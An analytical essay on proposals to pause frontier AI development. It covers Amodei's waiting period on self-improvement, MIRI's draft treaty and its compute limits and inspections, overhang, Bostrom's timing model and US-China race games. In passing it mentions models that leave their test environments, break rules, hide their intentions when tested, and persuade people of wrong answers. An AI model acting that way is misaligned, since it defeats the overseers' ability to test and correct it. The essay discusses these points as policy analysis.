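Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks careful developers can build it safely. His alternative targets recursive self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to make later frontier models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. During the wait, the company could still sell the new model and continue its research with older ones.

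The better the new model is at research, the more this slows a company. Suppose developing the next model would take 150 days with the old model's help. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the work takes 100 days without a wait. With a 75-day wait, the company does half the work with the old model in 75 days and the other half with the new one in 50, for a total of 125. But if the new model makes research ten times as fast, the wait lengthens the work from 15 days to more than 82. The rule would therefore slow research only a little while AI gives modest help, but would slow it greatly if research began to accelerate out of control, which is what Amodei is worried about.

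A company could try to avoid the wait by making many improvements too small to count as significant, or by saying that a model is still in training. The law would also have to separate forbidden from permitted research. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on the essay, Anthropic lets its safety and security staff use a new model during its own 14-day wait. But work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more capable too.

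Amodei's proposed legislation also includes something close to a conditional pause. Parekh reports that it would let government or licensed testers block internal training as well as releases, and would bar companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. This goes further than the plan Amodei published in mid-2026, which would let the government block only deployment.

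### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft is a complete treaty text with commentary, so readers can check whether its parts work together. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for this does not exist yet.

The treaty bans superintelligence, defined as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that definition to a half-trained model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. The treaty presumes that any developer who exceeds a limit without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent.

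Under the treaty, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an official list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so each country could veto the other's medium-sized AI projects. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, except for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Further training of models that predate the treaty would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

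These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, so the treaty would cap new models at about a twentieth of the compute that the 2023 letter would have allowed. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and because algorithms will probably improve before any treaty takes effect. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

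The treaty measures computing hardware in H100-equivalents, after the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, then update the register every 90 days. They would also have to get approval and give 14 days' notice to move chips. Companies could keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

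At the declared sites, inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Suspected secret sites would be subject to challenge inspections. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours after the coalition's Executive Council ordered an inspection, and could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the council acts only by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This seems a serious flaw in a treaty that exists largely because the two countries do not trust each other. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council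 vote to stop it. The US and China would also run their own intelligence operations, so a refusal would at least look suspicious.

The treaty also restricts research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think a compute limit would fail without them.

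A state could withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. These terms make the treaty harder to leave, but much more dangerous if the evidence of a violation is wrong. The paper acknowledges that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing, and that inspections could leak commercial and state secrets, but argues that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

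### What a compute limit means in chips

Inspectors can see chips, buildings and electricity bills, but not FLOP. An H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the treaty's standard precision. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption.

A thousand chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so 10²⁴ operations would take about 29 days. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost about $31 million. With cooling, they would draw a little over a megawatt, about as much as a thousand American homes. A government could easily afford this, and so could many companies.

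With more chips, a forbidden training run finishes sooner but is harder to hide. The table lists run times for each cluster, calculated with the same arithmetic, alongside Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily authorities could find it.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
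| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | Starting to get difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | Difficult |

Scher and colleagues estimate that lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips would cut the time for the smallest cluster from 5 years to 2. They set the monitoring threshold at that cluster's size because 2 years is still slow enough to discourage most cheats.

Suppose a government hides 1,000 chips and starts a forbidden run. The official register will not reveal the run, which could also begin and end between two of the 90-day updates. If a rival becomes suspicious in the first week and uses the treaty's normal procedure, the accused state has five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection with 24 hours' notice. If the council agrees quickly, about two weeks would remain to stop the run. With 10,000 chips, the run would be over before the explanation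 was due, so authorities would have to find a cluster of that size before anyone used it. Finding the chips afterwards would not undo the violation, because people can copy the trained model's files and hide them elsewhere.

A higher limit would be much easier to verify. If the treaty allowed runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheat would need 100,000 chips to break the limit in 29 days, and a cluster that large is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. But a lower limit leaves more room for error about what is dangerous, so there is a trade-off between caution and the confidence with which states can enforce the limit.

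A government that openly defied the treaty could restart large-scale training almost at once, because the treaty allows existing chips to keep running. Scher and colleagues note that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against this because it would also take away the benefits of current AI.

### Why a fixed limit wears out

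Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, training a model as capable as the one in the example would take far fewer than 1,000 chips within a few years.

| Years later | FLOP for the same capability | H100-equivalents for a 29-day run |
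|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 333 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 111 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 12 |

After one year, a developer could get the same capability without crossing the 10²⁴ limit, although it would still need approval. After four years, the cluster would be small enough to escape monitoring. The coalition could lower its thresholds to keep up, but cutting the 16-chip threshold by a factor of three each year would bring it below a single H100 within three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary offices and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

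The research restrictions are supposed to prevent this, and even a partly effective ban could help. If it reduced the annual improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 29-day run would take about ten years to shrink from 1,000 chips to 16, instead of just under four. But progress is uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, saved about two years' worth of compute at once. Another advance of that size could make the limits obsolete with little warning, and a different way of building AI might not need large clusters at all.

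Better chips also make clusters easier to hide. Counting in H100-equivalents keeps the legal limit the same when a new chip is several times as fast, but a cluster of the new chips takes up less space and may use less electricity. This is why the treaty restricts chip design too.

### What inspectors could and could not check

Anthropic made verification a condition of its support for a pause. According to Fortune (2026), in June 2026 the company favoured a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions". Scientific American added that laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down, and that Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The magazine also quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic meant it. A good verification system would make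 the company's sincerity less important, because nobody would have to rely on its word.

The missile comparison works best for hardware. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors waited outside former missile factories and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. AI chips also come from few places. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory and follow them to a data centre. Chips already in use are harder to track, and China is building its own supply chain.

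Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing, and an H100 looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. One method is to allow only slow cables between groups of chips. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than inference (running a finished model) does, so the operator can still serve customers but can't easily train a large model. This worked with the algorithms of 2025, but new ones may need less communication.

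*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development. They rely on security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people, including whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But many of the technologies do not exist yet, and others still need testing against people who try to break them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features inside chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. Until then, inspectors would probably have to be on site.

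Distributed training is harder to detect. A violator could split about 1,000 chips across 63 sites with 16 chips each. The treaty would still count them as one cluster, because they work together over a network, but no single site would look unusual. Slow internet connections make such training less efficient but do not prevent it. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the level the treaty would ban but six times its monitoring threshold.

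Work after the initial training is also hard to police. At the efficient rate that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about 73 days to reach 10²³, the treaty's limit for further training of older models. Somebody could therefore download a powerful existing model and break that limit on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, so from outside it can look like ordinary use. The limits also would not cover better prompting, because the treaty does not count it as training.

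Research ideas are even harder to monitor, because a few people can develop one with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Tracking most of these people may be feasible, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge. A secret programme with hundreds of staff would probably leak, but a small team with an unusual idea might not.

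Counting researchers also becomes less useful as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If a small group can do the work of a large one, fewer people know about a secret project and can report it.

When Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty, they could mostly leave inference alone because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if capabilities kept advancing before an agreement. Amodei's waiting period responds to that advance, and it depends entirely on knowing what a company uses its own model for. Satellite images can't show whether a model is fixing a security flaw or designing its successor. Somebody would have to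 read the internal logs and understand the research, so Amodei's proposed legislation would also put outside evaluators, whom Parekh compares to bank supervisors, inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

Compliance with a national law is easier to check than compliance with a treaty. An American agency could inspect a laboratory in San Francisco without China's consent, and it could demand documents, question staff under oath and prosecute those who lied. In Beijing, it would have to rely on intelligence or on an agreement that gave inspectors access.

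## Would a pause lower the danger or only delay it?

A pause in frontier training lowers the total risk only if the next systems turn out safer than they would have been without it. If everyone obeyed a one-year pause, no rival would use the time to get ahead. But if developers then built the same systems with the same methods, the pause would only have delayed the danger by a year.

### The case for buying time

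Supporters of a pause rely on four premises: safety research lags behind the technology, safety research can advance without more capable models, people will use the extra time to do that research, and a serious mistake would be hard to reverse.

There is decent evidence for the lag, such as the biological weapons trials that newer models overtook. But Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, thought alignment was keeping up. Developers had learned to train models on human feedback, and GPT-4 mostly did what its users wanted. Critics pointed to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give forbidden answers. Belrose replied that even very good people can be manipulated. That distinction is fair, but the Hugging Face incident is harder to explain as manipulation.

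The premise about how people will use the time is the weakest, because a halt does not oblige anyone to do safety research. A company barred from training a bigger model can move its engineers to cheaper or more convenient products. A halt might also reduce the revenue and investment that fund its safety work. Belrose expected governments to require approval for safety experiments that might also improve capabilities, which would slow the research. No leading company has paused for long enough to show what its staff would do. Developers would have a much stronger reason to do safety research if a pause came with research money and ended only when they produced safety evidence.

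Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the developer can correct it after the first complaints, and a halt mostly postpones the correction. Developers who lost control of an AI system would not get another chance. Belrose agreed that having to get a system right the first time is the worst situation, but she saw this as a reason not to pause. She argued that if AI improves in small steps, developers can fix each model's faults and use it to help align a slightly stronger successor, whereas a pause could replace several of those steps with one big one.

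### Can safety research advance without better models?

Belrose's main objection was that alignment researchers need current models. They learn by repeatedly changing a model and observing the result, and a halt in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker systems. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments, and in her view achieved very little. Much of what worked later, including training on human feedback, also made models more useful, so she doubted that anyone could stop capability research while alignment research continued.

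The years before 2020 are not a very close comparison. The field was tiny then, and researchers had no capable model to study, whereas a halt would leave them with every model that already existed. The models available in 2026 are also much better subjects than GPT-4, because they carry out long tasks on their own and sometimes break rules in ways that matter. Researchers do not need a more capable model to study why a model left its test environment, or whether a new training method stops it from doing so.

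But experiments on today's models cannot show whether a safety method will work on a system that can defeat human control. A method might succeed with a model that is careless about its instructions but fail with one that recognises the test and hides its intentions. These experiments can therefore rule out bad methods more reliably than confirm good ones. For this reason, I think Belrose's objection has some force against a pause of several decades, but much less against one of a year or two.

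AI also speeds up safety research, but by less than it speeds up coding. Suppose that half the work in a safety project is writing code and running experiments, and AI makes this half eight times as fast, in line with the rise in Anthropic's code output. If the other half, deciding what to test and judging the results, takes as long as before, the whole project takes about 56% of the original time. A one-year pause would then allow about 1.8 years of work at the old pace. To speed up the work much more, researchers would have to hand the judging to AI as well, which is risky because training on human feedback has already made some models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

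The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then examine the actual system and use it to help with the work. In one of his examples, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. The risk would fall by almost half in the first 1.3 years, and by less than a quarter of what was left over the next five. These rates are assumptions, but if they are even roughly right, a short pause at that point would lower the risk far more than the same pause several years earlier.

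### How overhang works

An overhang is unused capacity that builds up during a pause. If the training compute a company can afford grows fourfold a year, and chip production continues through a one-year halt, the company's first training run after the halt can be four times as large as its last one before it.

Without a halt, the company would have reached the same size by the same date, but gradually. If it trained a new model every three months, each would use about 1.4 times as much compute as the one before. The pause therefore removes the models in between, which would have given people a chance to notice problems while they were smaller, but it doesn't make the final model any bigger. Most of the delay also disappears, because the company is nearly back on its old schedule once it finishes the first big run.

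Better algorithms can add to the jump. At the rate of improvement used earlier, a year of research lets the same chips do the work of three times as many. The table multiplies the two effects to show how much larger the first run could be, measured by the compute it would have needed with the old algorithms.

| What continues during the halt | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in affordable compute, and research on algorithms | 12 times | 144 times |
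| Growth in affordable compute only | 4 times | 16 times |
| Research on algorithms only | 3 times | 9 times |
| Research on algorithms at a reduced rate (1.5-fold a year) | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Neither | No increase | No increase |

Limiting chips therefore helps a lot, but if a halt leaves algorithm research alone, AI capabilities will still jump when it ends. Even without new chips, a company could also train for longer on its old ones or move some of them from serving customers to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in training run length at about 1.4-fold a year.

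Fourfold growth is a reasonable assumption for the leading companies at present. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, because the performance a dollar buys has risen only about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. A company that kept its chip budget constant would get a much smaller overhang.

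The leading AI companies probably cannot keep expanding their computing power at the recent rate through a long pause. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The leading companies can outgrow the total only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that once they have most of it, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year to sustain fourfold growth, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

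A halt would probably also reduce that investment. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that a pause would slow infrastructure construction and researcher hiring as well as training. If several inputs stop growing together, less unused capacity will have built up by the time the pause ends. This seems right for companies whose investors are paying for the next big model. It applies less to chips that serve existing customers, because companies would still buy those during a halt and could use many of them for training later.

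Researchers disagree about whether limiting compute would also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which new ideas depend on computing power for experiments, and halving compute growth halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines a catalogue of past innovations and estimates how many of them researchers could still have discovered under various compute limits. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although caps 10 to 100 times below the 2025 frontier might have some effect. I find the catalogue somewhat more convincing because it looks at actual discoveries, but researchers chose the experiments behind them when larger ones were also possible, and the next important ideas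 may need more compute.

The danger also depends on how the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that an overhang does no harm while a limit on training compute remains in place and can't be evaded. A regulator could therefore raise the limit gradually. Suppose a company can afford training runs four times as large as the limit allows, and that this amount grows fourfold a year. If the limit rises eightfold a year, the company catches up after two years, and models trained every three months each use about 1.7 times as much compute as the last. Those steps are larger than the 1.4 times that fourfold annual growth would produce, but much smaller than a sudden fourfold jump. The regulator would have to resist companies that want the limit lifted all at once.

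A pause can lower the total risk even if development speeds up afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares two effects of pausing. People live longer with the model they already have, but faster progress afterwards shortens the time they spend with each of the more dangerous models that follow. In this analysis the effects cancel out for a pause that starts at month 12.8, while an earlier pause lowers the risk and a later one increases it. The result for early pauses assumes that the danger of each advance is proportional to its speed. If going twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, as people who worry about overhang believe, an early pause could increase the risk too.

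This seems to conflict with Bostrom's preference for a late pause. The case for a late pause depends on researchers learning enough from a very capable model to outweigh the risk of having it. That is more likely if the model stays in a secure laboratory during the pause than if millions of people keep using it.

### What delay costs the living

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which he says leaves out other important considerations.

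His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second number is the remaining life expectancy if everyone's risk of death stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

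The choice is more interesting when waiting makes the launch safer. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if developers launch now, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that gives living people the most expected years of life is then:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, launching immediately is best in the model. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best wait is about eight months. His results for other cases vary widely.

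| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes the most sense when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then being prepared to slow down before deploying it fully.

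Some of these results depend heavily on how much people value years of life in the distant future. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch now. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch. The same change lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to 2.6 years.

Under the model, launching can also be the best choice when the risk is very large. If safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is once the risk has fallen to about 19%, even if it started much higher. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that most people would never accept such a gamble in return for a very long life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent first. People's stated worries do not match the model either. Bostrom argues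 that the old have more to gain from an early launch than the young, but in the AI Policy Institute's poll, the oldest voters were the most worried about AI. They may doubt the promised cures or care about their grandchildren.

### How much safety must a year buy?

A simpler calculation gives the break-even point for a one-year delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would have prevented nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in the deaths of about 0.7% of people now living.

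If the chance that AI kills everyone is 10% now, someone alive today has a 90% chance of surviving the launch. With a one-year pause, that person must first survive the year, which they have a 99.3% chance of doing, and then survive the launch. Their overall chance stays at 90% if the risk at launch falls to 9.37%, because 0.993 × 0.9063 is 0.9. A one-year pause is therefore worthwhile for living people if it cuts the risk by more than 0.63 percentage points.

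The table shows the required cut for other starting risks. The last column repeats the calculation with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%.

| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | Required cut at 0.7% deaths a year | Required cut at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 points | Impossible |
| 5% | 0.67 points | 2.4 points |
| 10% | 0.63 points | 2.3 points |
| 20% | 0.56 points | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 0.35 points | 1.3 points |

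The percentage-point cut in risk needed to justify a one-year pause does not change much with the starting risk, so it is a far larger share of a small risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would need a year of safety research to remove 70% of it, while someone who puts it at 50% would need less than a hundredth of it removed. If safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, a one-year pause is worthwhile at a starting risk of 10%, where it cuts the risk by one percentage point, but not at 5%, where the cut is half a point.

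The lower death rate is better for evaluating a short pause. Bostrom chose 2.5% because a constant rate at that level gives people an average of 40 more years to live. But most people alive today are fairly young, and their risk of dying next year is much lower than it will be later. His model therefore makes the loss from the first year of waiting look more than three times as large as it is. This matters most for moderate risks, where the model often recommends an immediate launch.

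Other assumptions overstate or understate the harm of delay. AI might prevent only some deaths, and less advanced AI could prevent many of them without superintelligence. But a pause also delays relief from pain, disability and poverty, which a count of deaths leaves out. If an overhang lets companies catch up quickly after the pause, cures arrive with less delay, but researchers also get less extra time before the most dangerous models appear.

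Nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety. Two people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about a pause because one expects that year to produce a breakthrough and the other expects inconclusive experiments.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, while a year's delay would harm them very little. If together they matter ten times as much as everyone alive today, the required cut in risk, starting from 10%, drops from 0.63 percentage points to about 0.06. If they matter a hundred times as much, it drops to about 0.006.

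Bostrom himself once gave far more weight to future lives. Haggstrom cites his 2013 estimate that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives, which is more than the number of people who die in a year. By that estimate, even a reduction that small would justify a year's delay.

The cut in AI risk needed to justify a pause cannot shrink to zero, though, however many future people there might be, because other things could also destroy humanity during the wait. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove it. If the risk from AI is 10%, a year's pause would have to cut that risk by about 0.09 percentage points. This is still much less than the cut required when only living people are counted.

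Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* largely debated whether it made sense to leave out future generations. One critic argued that existing people do care about humanity's future, so even an analysis of their interests should include it. Another replied that people show little sign of this in how they save, vote or have children, and cited a survey in which participants did not see extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom defended his approach as one part of a broader moral view. I think that is reasonable, but it means nobody should treat his waiting times as a recommendation for society as a whole. People can care much less about the future than Bostrom did in 2013 and still want a longer pause than is optimal in his new model.

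### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in 2023. He was unsure whether a short pause would be good or bad, but feared it would become indefinite. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. This could happen through an explicit ban, repeated extensions of a temporary halt, or safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

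Officials might keep extending a pause for several good reasons. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions, so development might never resume under a rule that requires such proof. The overhang also grows as the pause continues, which makes the pause more frightening to lift. Bostrom adds that people can put off a frightening decision indefinitely by always preferring to wait a little longer. Barnett also worried that as training became cheaper, governments could maintain the pause only by watching everyone who had a computer, and that the resulting police state might outlast the pause.

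A pause has to reduce risk by much more to break even if there is even a small chance that it becomes permanent. At a starting risk of 20%, a one-year pause that is certain to end has to cut the risk by 0.56 percentage points. If there is a 1% chance that the pause becomes permanent and living people never get the benefits of superintelligence, the required cut rises to 1.4 points. At a 5% chance, it rises to 4.8 points. Future generations might also lose a great deal from a permanent ban, but this would not be as bad as extinction if people could still live good lives without superintelligence.

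The usual reply to the worry that a pause would become permanent is that the law could make it expire after a year unless legislators voted to renew it. That makes an accidental permanent ban much less likely, but a frightened legislature could still renew the pause every year. The pause could also expire before the systems are safe.

Bostrom's calculations suggest that the launch date should depend partly on test results. In one version of his model, developers test a system repeatedly and wait longer if it fails. Compared with the best fixed delay, testing brought the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario, while the risk at launch rose slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, it delayed the average launch from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduced the risk from 20.2% to 17.3%. By his measure, people were better off in both cases. A pause could expire on a set date unless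 a system had failed specified tests, with a limit on the length of each extension. The tests would have to be good enough to tell a dangerous system from a safe one, and the people in charge would have to be willing to act on a pass as well as a failure.

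## Could rival companies and governments agree to slow down?

A pause works best if everyone stops, because a company or country that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. If each side expects the other to carry on, neither will stop, even if both would prefer a slower race. Whether they can agree to slow down depends largely on how bad they think losing control of AI would be.

### Two games

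*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, each of which either races or pauses. A state that wins safely scores 1. In the harshest version, where the winner takes everything, a state scores 0 if its rival wins safely. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose *C*, the harm from a catastrophe. A winner that raced loses control 15% of the time, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and a winner that paused never does. Racing also speeds up development, so with the lower of the paper's two levels of uncertainty, a state that races against an equally capable but pausing rival wins about 82% of the time.

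Suppose *C* is 1, so a catastrophe is as bad as a victory is good. If the US races while China pauses, the US wins safely about 69% of the time and causes a catastrophe about 12% of the time, for an average score of 0.57. The table applies the paper's formula to all four combinations, with the US score first in each cell.

| *C* = 1 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
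| **US races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The US and China each score more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 0.28. If both paused, each would get 0.50.

Now suppose that *C* is 3.

| *C* = 3 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **US races** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

Each state now does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to chase a hare. A mutual pause is stable because neither side gains by breaking it, but so is a mutual race, because neither side wants to be the only one to stop.

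The first game becomes the second when *C* exceeds about 1.6. Above that point, a state's choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will pause.

| Cost of a catastrophe (*C*) | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | Racing is better even at 100% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 9 | Pausing is better even at 0% |

Inspections are therefore most useful in the middle of this range. Proof that China had stopped could change the US decision at *C* = 2, but at *C* = 1 it would only make racing more attractive to the US.

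The switch also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the switch would come at a *C* of about 2.9, and at a 30% risk it would come at about 0.6. In the model, a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. *C* measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, which helps explain how warnings can backfire. If a warning convinces officials that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, but also that victory would be worth twice as much, *C* stays the same and so does their choice.

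### When a mutual pause is stable

In the paper's formula, a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if:

*C* ≥ (*WL*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) − 1

Here *r* is the risk from racing, and *L* is the state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser gets as much as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). *σ* measures how much luck, rather than capability, decides the race. The table gives the lowest *C* at which each side would keep to a mutual pause.

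| Situation | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal rivals, *σ* doubled to 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leader would win 80% of the time | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| Leader would win 95% of the time | 0 | 3.9 |

Rivals can agree to a pause more easily if the loser of the race would still share in the benefits, or if none of them can be confident of winning. When one rival has a large lead, it is much more willing to pause, but the laggard is much less willing because it would probably lose a race in which both sides were careful.

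In the worst version of this, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it. For example, if the leader would normally win 95% of the time and *C* is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races, raising its chance of winning from 5% to 19%.

The paper concludes that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. This is a convincing reply to people who say that racing is always the rational choice, but it is much weaker as a forecast. The model has two players who each choose once, know how bad a catastrophe would be and behave as unified actors. In reality, a president may care more about the next election than about the state's interests. The paper acknowledges these simplifications and predicts that adding more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

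A more serious problem is the assumption that a pause removes all the risk and that the delay does no harm. If a pause reduced the risk only from 15% to 10%, and racing gave the same advantage in speed, equal rivals would need a *C* of about 6 instead of 1.6. States therefore have much less reason to agree on a pause if they doubt that anyone will use the time well.

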